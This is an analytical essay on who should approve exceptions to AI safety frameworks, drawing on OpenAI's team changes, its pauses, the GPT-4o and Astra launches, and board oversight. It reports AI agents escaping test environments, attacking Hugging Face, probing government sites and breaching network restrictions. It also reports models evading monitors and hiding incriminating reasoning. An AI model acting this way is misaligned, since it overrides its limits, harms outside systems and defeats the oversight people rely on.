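OpenAI has repeatedly moved, merged or disbanded its safety teams, and its framework does not prevent this. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of its existing computing power and hoped to solve the problem within four years, Fortune (2024) reported. Researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, so the team's supply limited how much work it could do.

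The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI's leaders replied that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for release, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

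The team never got the computing power it had been promised, according to a Fortune report cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The pledge may have left room for argument about what OpenAI owed and when, because it promised a share of the resources OpenAI had in 2023 toward a goal four years away. Either way, the team depended on the company's leaders for computing power, and staff in that position would find it awkward to refuse those leaders an exception.

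Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024 the company's staff working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had shrunk from about 30 to about 16. In October, Miles Brundage resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for such systems, and the company disbanded his team too.

At least three heads of the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, left the role in about two years. Obsolete reported that OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024 and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change publicly when it happened. A former senior employee said Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all".

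After Candela's move, OpenAI put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had chaired for two months. A spokesperson said the group's one-year leadership terms balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Her term as chair would have ended by then unless OpenAI had renewed it.

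OpenAI also changed its reporting lines that month. The safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose job as vice president of research grew to include safety, Maxwell Zeff reported for WIRED. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

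Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He told WIRED that safety needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That is a good reason for the merger, because safety staff who join a project at the start know more about it and can fix problems before anyone needs an exception. But the merger also makes them less independent, because a research team's request to skip a safeguard may now go to people who share its boss.

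A dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team followed in August. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and called the change streamlining. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defending the restructuring as a "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development.

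OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its original story and apologised for it in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). According to the correction, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's denial on 18 August.

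Both sides agree that different people now lead different subjects. OpenAI had told Obsolete more than a year earlier that several teams shared the preparedness work. They disagree largely about whether this still amounts to a team. For exceptions, it matters more whether one person sees all the requests. Suppose the biology lead accepts human readers as a substitute for missing tests, and a week later the cybersecurity lead accepts the same readers for a different gap. Each decision might be sound on its own, but together they could give the readers twice as many conversations as they can handle. Jain could catch this if both leads have to tell her before accepting a substitute.

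Turnover alone doesn't prove that executives pressured safety staff. Some people left for rival companies or founded new ones, and one of Axios' sources described top executives' departures in 2026 as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. None of these reports describes an employee losing a job for refusing an exception to the Preparedness Framework.

The closest case concerned a different kind of harm. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. They would face the same problem if a company dismissed an officer who had just refused an exception, because the company could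 give another reason, which might be true.

Safety staff also face commercial pressure even when no manager threatens them. AI companies commonly pay employees partly in stock, and CTech put OpenAI's potential value in a public offering at around $1 trillion. A safety researcher who delays an important launch shortly before the offering could reduce the value of their own shares and their colleagues'.

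### The right to refuse and the right to grant

So far, "approval" has covered two powers that a company can separate: the right to refuse an exception and the right to grant one. If the Thursday company gave its safety staff only the right to refuse, they could block the launch, but even if they agreed to it, the product team would still need a signature from whoever held the right to grant the exception.

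Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 dangerous requests, the safety staff would mistakenly approve 10 and the chief executive 40. If their mistakes were independent, requiring both to approve would let through 4. It would also block more harmless requests. If the staff would mistakenly refuse 20 out of 100 harmless requests and the chief executive 5, the two together would block 24. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because the chief executive relies on evidence from the staff. At worst, the chief executive would approve everything the staff approved, and all 10 of the dangerous requests the staff approved would get through.

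The main reason not to let safety staff grant exceptions is that they would come under pressure to do so and are the people least able to resist it. A product team that needed only their approval could focus its pressure on them, with help from executives who control their budget and their next jobs. The chief executive could then tell the board that the safety team had approved the exception. If safety staff can only refuse exceptions, a more senior person still has to sign each one and take responsibility for the risk.

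Their expertise also covers only part of the decision. A tester can judge that human readers will miss more dangerous answers than the filter would, but months of attacking the filter do not qualify anyone to decide alone whether customers' need for the product justifies that extra danger to the public. The staff's knowledge is a strong basis for finding a substitute inadequate, and a company could reasonably make that finding binding.

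Wrongly refusing an exception leaves the safeguard in place and gives the product team a strong reason to appeal, but wrongly approving one may endanger people who do not know about it and so cannot object. Delay can also cause harm, but someone inside the company will usually raise that concern.

Still, if the chief executive approves every request that safety staff don't refuse, the staff effectively decide whether a launch proceeds, and they would face nearly the same pressure as if they could grant exceptions themselves. Their right to refuse therefore needs some protection. The company could require their explicit written consent, so that a busy tester's silence does not count as approval, and it could bar the chief executive from replacing them while a request is pending. The right must also cover interpretations of the policy. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety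 report, telling TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Staff who could refuse only formal waivers could not have objected, because under that interpretation the release did not need one.

Safety staff should probably be able to grant very small exceptions. A chief executive doesn't need to decide whether a test may finish three days late, particularly if the extra time improves it. If Anthropic's officer had been able to grant a single extension of up to a week, with a written reason that someone else would later read, the 2024 delay could have been a waiver instead of a lapse. Limiting the length and number of extensions would prevent a series of short ones from effectively moving the deadline.

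### Accountability and excessive caution

A serious drawback of giving safety staff a veto is that they can easily use it too often, because they may bear little of the loss when they refuse a launch. They will be questioned if they approve a launch that goes wrong, but if they refuse one that would have gone well, the loss falls on customers and sales staff, and nobody will know the refusal was a mistake. A veto also lets an employee overrule a chief executive who answers to the board for the company's results. OpenAI's rule that its advisory group cannot "filibuster" presumably reflects such worries.

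Strictly enforcing a safety policy can make a company less safe. By Anthropic's account, its evaluations would have been worse if someone there had insisted on the three-month deadline in 2024.

The company should make the staff accountable for their veto by attaching duties to it. They could have two working days to refuse the Thursday request, and if they refused, they would have to explain in writing which protection was missing and what would fix it. If they missed the deadline, the request would move to a more senior level with the safeguard still in force. The product team could appeal a refusal to the same level, but the chief executive could not override a refusal alone. The company should also name the people who hold the veto, because outsiders can hardly judge their independence without knowing who they are. OpenAI's framework did not identify the members of the Safety Advisory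 Group when Obsolete examined it in 2025.

These duties would also discourage excessive caution, though they would not remove it. The reported pressure at OpenAI has mostly been toward less caution. Obsolete cited an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, though a company spokesperson suggested that this description was unfair. In a 2026 memo, Chen acknowledged that release cycles had become much shorter. A company in that position can probably tolerate some unnecessary refusals, especially if the product team can appeal them within a week.

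David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 also raises doubt about whether a new rule would change much. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to a Chinese-language article, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule and argued that its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

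If Robinson is right, staff at such a company might hold a veto for years and never feel able to use it. Outsiders would be more likely to notice if the company published how many exception requests its staff received, approved and refused each year, and how many teams changed or withdrew after an objection. A year with no refusals but many withdrawn requests would suggest that teams took the veto seriously. If the staff approved every request unchanged while launches kept getting faster, the board would have good reason to ask them privately why.

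## Approval by chief executives

Safety staff may know a safeguard best, but they cannot give orders to the rest of the company. Under the Thursday proposal, another department would have to lend trained readers, and engineers would have to send those readers every biology conversation in the untested languages. If the company postpones the launch instead, the sales staff have to explain the delay to customers. The chief executive can instruct all these people in one afternoon, which is probably the main practical reason Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both leave launch decisions at that level.

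A chief executive can also decide within hours, without waiting for a quorum, and is responsible for considering the whole company. If required tests are missing, a safety officer thinks mainly about what they might have found, while the chief executive also considers whether a hospital is waiting for the product or a late launch would trigger a contract penalty.

Approval by the chief executive also makes responsibility easier to trace. If a committee of five approves an exception that ends badly, each member can claim to have relied on the other four. If the chief executive alone approves it, the board knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss. This accountability depends on the board being able to enforce a dismissal. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

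### The chief executive's stake in a launch

Suppose a three-week delay would cost the Thursday company $20 million, and launching without the tests adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, five times the cost of waiting. But the owners cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If the company is worth $10 billion, their expected loss from the added risk is at most $10 million, so launching on time looks better for them than waiting. A chief executive who works for those owners could make this calculation honestly and still approve an exception that is bad for the public.

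Most chief executives also have personal reasons to launch. They often hold stock and may have announced the launch date themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that their different responses to safety risks could put them on different release schedules. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it said publicly that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

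*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Astra then used so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier. At about the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival developers, though agreement could be hard to reach. A chief executive who wants rivals to pause too is presumably aware of what the company would lose by pausing alone.

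### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how executives can rush a safety review without approving an exception. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet it. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. Testers then did the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees, and one of the three people said "we basically failed at the process."

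OpenAI disputed this. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. A representative of the preparedness team said that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team did not want to do it again.

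None of these people described a required test that the team had skipped, so OpenAI may not have needed an exception. Its leaders had set the launch date first, which limited how long the safety staff could look for problems. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group beforehand that it would have little time to analyse the results. A required minimum period between the end of testing and the launch would have changed this, but a rule about who signs exceptions would not.

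In April, the preparedness representative had seen that time would be short and agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan made it much easier to reject the newer version, because the company could still have kept its launch date and held its party.

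The plan's weakness was that, as described, it covered alarming results but not incomplete ones, and a hurried test is less likely to produce an alarming result. The Thursday company could improve on the plan by agreeing weeks ahead to launch with the older model in any language whose tests were unfinished.

### Missed commitments at Google and xAI

Companies have sometimes missed a published commitment without telling the public who, if anyone, approved the exception. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public releases. On 25 March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and soon opened it to users of its free app. In early April a Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had not published the model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, because the release was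 experimental, and that it had already done safety testing. Google published the card about three weeks after the first release.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed on 10 May without any acknowledgement on the company's official channels, TechCrunch reported. xAI published a finished framework in August, more than three months late.

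Google interpreted its promise in its own favour, so that an experimental release did not count as a release. On that reading, no report was due and nobody had to approve a delay. xAI gave no public reason at the time, so outsiders can't tell whether Musk allowed the delay or nobody was tracking the deadline. Both commitments concerned documents, and neither case proves that a model reached the public without a required safeguard. But late documents keep outsiders from checking the safeguards during the weeks when a new model is attracting most of its first users.

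Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw "an emerging pattern" of developers launching models well before publishing the promised documentation, or without publishing it at all (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

The argument that a chief executive is accountable holds only if the chief executive actually decides. If a deadline can pass without anyone's signature, the board has no decision to question. A company could easily fix this by requiring a signed and published extension for every deadline it is about to miss.

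### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused valuable work for safety reasons. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

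| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Stated condition or trigger for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
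| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October, by OpenAI's later account | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break through the restrictions |

In August OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Forlini reported that experts had told Fortune the computing power for investigating the July incident alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

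OpenAI has not made clear who ordered either pause, and its August posts use "we" throughout. Altman defended the first pause, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", Axios reported. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters. Under the company's framework, a decision of this size would normally belong to Altman or someone he had designated, so Altman probably approved it, but neither man's published remarks confirm this.

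In the September incident, monitoring software detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If this was a top-priority alert, OpenAI stopped the run about two hours later than its 30-minute rule allowed.

The wider pause seems to have taken longer. OpenAI later dated it from 20 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, put the decision on or just after Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites. OpenAI wrote, in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*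 (2026), that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. Most likely, OpenAI counted from the first stop, and its leaders extended the pause to other work up to five days later.

So the fastest stop did not need a chief executive. OpenAI has since made such stops faster. EconoTimes reported that the company's systems now pause a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, and that a central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A chief executive's authority matters more for the wider pause, because no single research team can halt all the others' work.

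OpenAI resumed work on 1 October after adding blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞. For both restarts, the company set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the August restart without mentioning approval by the board or anyone outside the company.

### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and began releasing the model on 3 September. It had been strengthening Astra's safeguards for several weeks by then, so the release was less hurried than the dates suggest. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cybersecurity functions remained limited to a small group of testers.

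In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's condition for release. It had tested whether people could trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other layers, such as filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, to catch the rest. OpenAI also tested whether each model would attack nearby systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

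Two days later, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes out as it works, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The model behaved better in most tests but would be harder to catch if it misbehaved, and monitoring was one of the protections OpenAI had added for this launch.

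OpenAI accepted residual risk in releasing the model. Its framework permits the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so the company did not need a waiver if it was right that its safeguards were sufficient. Reasonable people could have made the same decision, particularly since the model's stricter refusals and better behaviour were real gains. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing the unfavourable results on launch day.

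But "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so somebody had to decide that better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring. Neither post identifies that person or reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate, at a company that was preparing to sell shares and trying to overtake Anthropic. This doesn't show that the decision was wrong, but the public has to trust that the approver was independent where the evidence was most mixed.

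### A model held back and a training run delayed

The strongest evidence in favour of executive control came on 28 September, when OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company's leaders did not overrule their staff, even though customers would probably have wanted the product.

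That was easier because OpenAI had just paused training for the second time in three months, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A launch that week would have been hard to defend, however good the model was.

Anthropic took longer to slow down. In August it argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of a chief executive's willingness to act early than a pause after an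 accident would be.

The six-week delay may have a very small effect on the pace of AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled it in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference.

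The six-week delay still benefits the public if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious security weakness, even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. But because the delay is estimated to have so little effect on progress, it is weak evidence that a chief executive would accept a large competitive loss for safety.

### Stopping work and granting an exception

The public record probably makes chief executives look more careful than they are. Companies announce their pauses, often explaining how seriously they take safety, but an executive who quietly accepts a doubtful substitute for a safeguard has no reason to announce it. The known cases therefore include most of the big refusals to grant exceptions and perhaps very few of the approvals.

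Carrying on can also hurt a company more than stopping. By September, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing developers to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. A request like Thursday's is different because customers are waiting, the danger is uncertain, and nobody outside the company knows that a test is missing. The GPT-4o launch was closer to that situation than either pause was, and OpenAI kept the launch date.

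An executive who stops work also has to decide when to restart it, and that second decision is much more like granting an exception. Every idle day costs money, so the executive has a growing reason to find that the conditions for restarting have been met. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under new security requirements, and 23 days later an agent got past the network restrictions in the company's training systems. OpenAI acknowledged that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS. An independent reviewer might also have missed the gap, but would have had less reason to hurry.

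Chief executives also depend on what others tell them. According to remarks by Pachocki that Constantin reported, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. A chief executive briefed by the same people would probably have underestimated it too.

Adding a second approver makes requests take longer, and each approver can assume that the other has checked the evidence. The company can limit both problems by keeping the chief executive's signature compulsory and requiring the second person to write a separate reason. The chief executive then remains fully answerable to the board but can't lower a protection alone.

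On Monday, the chief executive of the company planning a Thursday launch should be free to postpone it, or to launch in English and Spanish only, without anyone else's approval, because both choices keep the promised protection in place. Launching in every language with staff readers instead of finished tests would reduce that protection for at least three weeks, so the chief executive should need the agreement of someone who would lose nothing if the launch were delayed.

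## Approval or reversal by boards and trusts

A director who has no job at the company and owns few of its shares can refuse an exception without risking a salary, and the board as a whole can dismiss the chief executive, which no employee can do. But these outside directors meet only occasionally, usually know little about how a safety filter works, and get most of their information from the executives they supervise.

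### Approving first and reversing later

If the Thursday company's rules require the board to approve exceptions, the product team cannot launch until the directors have voted. If the rules only let the board reverse a decision, the team can launch once the chief executive agrees, and the directors can order it to stop afterwards.

| What happens if... | Board must approve first | Board may reverse afterwards |
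|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the directors | The team cannot launch without breaking the rule | The team launches, and the board may never discuss it |
| The directors cannot meet by Thursday | The launch waits | The launch goes ahead |
| The directors split evenly | The launch does not happen | The launch stands |
| The directors next meet in four weeks | The testers have finished, so nobody needs the exception | The testers have finished, so the board has nothing left to reverse |

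If the directors do nothing, the safeguard stays in place under an approval rule, but the exception stands under a reversal rule. This is a particular problem for short exceptions. The Thursday launch needs an exception for only three weeks, so a board that meets every two months could have unlimited power to reverse it but not meet until after it had expired.

Reversal also gets harder once a product has customers. If directors refuse an exception before release, the company has to make some apologies and perhaps loses a few contracts. A month after release, a bank may have built the model into its call centre, and directors who switch it off will harm people who did nothing wrong, to prevent an attack that may never come. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed for existing customers' dependence on a model, although the danger from it would be the same with new customers. If a model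 already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Even in an emergency, it planned to add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers.

A power to reverse exceptions is still useful because a large developer changes its products constantly, and directors who had to approve every change would soon stop reading the papers. If an exception will last a year, a board that learns of it in the second month can still prevent most of the risk by reversing it, unless the company has published the model's weights.

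### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, which invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, set up the Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. It was a joint committee of the two companies, not a board of directors, and had no power over either company's management. OpenAI's directors had few other formal safety processes to ask about, so they needed accurate reports of what the committee had approved.

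In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then a director, later learned that the board had approved only one. Altman may have been careless or misinformed rather than dishonest. Either way, the directors believed for a time that the joint board had approved two enhancements that it had not.

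Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Even a limited test gives users a model that nobody has approved, though the people running it can sincerely think it too early to ask for approval because they see the test as a way to find out whether the model is ready. OpenAI's directors were badly placed to prevent the test in India, because they could not discipline Microsoft's staff and would hear of it only if someone told them.

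The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, is about whether the model needed the review. Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. If she is right, Altman said the company's lawyers had interpreted the rules as allowing this when they had not.

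Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had made a similar accusation in a memo to fellow directors. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the joint board. But the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, weakens the memo as evidence. Sutskever testified that the screenshots in that section all came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board. On whether Altman had wanted it to, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

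So the memo and the testimony are one witness's account. Murati knows at first hand what Altman told her, but the lawyers are the best witnesses to what they advised. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman denied under cross-examination that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself honest and trustworthy. That general denial leaves the question about GPT-4 Turbo open.

The witnesses also had their own interests. Murati now runs a rival AI company. Sutskever does too, but he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. If those ties influenced him, they would have made him gentler on OpenAI, so his admission about the memo is a little less damaging to Altman's critics than it first appears. But the admission also fits the rest of his testimony, since he never claimed to have checked Murati's account.

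If the joint board had sent OpenAI's directors a note of each decision, giving the model, the features and the date, most of this could have been settled at the time, and Toner would not have had to discover the discrepancy herself. The notes would also have had to cover exempted models and name whoever exempted them. Otherwise the directors could not have distinguished a model that did not need a review from one that had avoided it.

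### Altman's dismissal and return

By autumn 2023, several directors no longer trusted what Altman told them. Toner testified in 2026 that the company routinely left directors uninformed about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was hardly neutral, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and its executives may not have thought it needed the board's attention.

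Toner also said that Altman had often given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so that directors could not tell how well those processes worked. OpenAI replied that it was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

The directors gathered their evidence in secret. Sutskever testified that independent directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots, and he sent three of them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and waited until most directors were "not obviously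 friendly" with Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Its only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft learned of the plan moments before. The investment firm Thrive had been about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares for millions of dollars. Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would proceed only if Altman came back. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave.

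Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was a defensible reading of the mission, because the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI had a duty to humanity and not to investors. But it gave employees no reason to side with the board. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but that the board had not faced such circumstances.

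Although Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, she too wanted him back. She told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reported. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. The board had evidently dismissed Altman without a settled plan.

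Altman returned less than five days after his dismissal. Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, joined after discussions with Altman about who should serve, although Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated the dismissal for the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's finding that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal.

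If WilmerHale was right, the crisis is weak evidence of how employees would react to a board that refused to release a dangerous model. The directors gave staff almost no explanation and asked them to accept the loss of a popular leader, and probably of a large payout, rather than a delay for a stated safety reason. A board that could point to an unfinished test might well find more support.

The episode is much stronger evidence that boards need their own sources of information. The directors needed facts about the company's safety processes, and their usual source was the man they were investigating. They gathered other evidence in secret, partly because they seldom spoke to staff in the normal course of business. Even Sutskever had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often that year. If directors met the company's testers every month without executives present, an awkward question about a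 missing test would be routine, and nobody would need to gather evidence secretly by photographing a screen.

The crisis also suggests that the power to dismiss a chief executive is a poor way to control exceptions. Dismissal is so disruptive that a board can hardly use it because three weeks of tests are unfinished, and executives know this. A right to refuse one launch is a much smaller power, but directors could use it several times a year without threatening anyone's job. They would still need the power to dismiss in case the chief executive ignored a refusal.

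### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, after the crisis, OpenAI announced a committee of directors to oversee safety. Altman, the chief executive, was to lead it, so he would have helped to review his own decisions. De Kai, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, told WRVO (2024) that "unelected tech executives" should not be in charge of such choices and that governments needed to set rules.

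OpenAI changed this within four months. In OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company announced that the committee would become an independent body of the board with four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
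- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

The mix of backgrounds is sensible because the committee has to judge technical evidence, security and legal duties. But Kolter is the only academic machine learning researcher on the committee, and the others may defer to him on whether a test is good enough. D'Angelo brings different experience, since he was on the board that dismissed Altman and saw what happened next.

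The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives reports on models after release and meets the safety and security teams regularly. Together with the full board, it can delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". This power is stronger than a right to reverse a decision afterwards, because the directors can act before customers have the product, but weaker than an approval right, because the launch goes ahead unless they object. To object in time, they need to see the evaluation results before the launch. In its 2024 announcement, the company did not promise any minimum period for reading them.

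The committee's first published case was its review of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four days after releasing an early version of the model, OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the criteria for launching it and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI did not report when the review took place, what the directors asked, or whether the launch would have waited for them.

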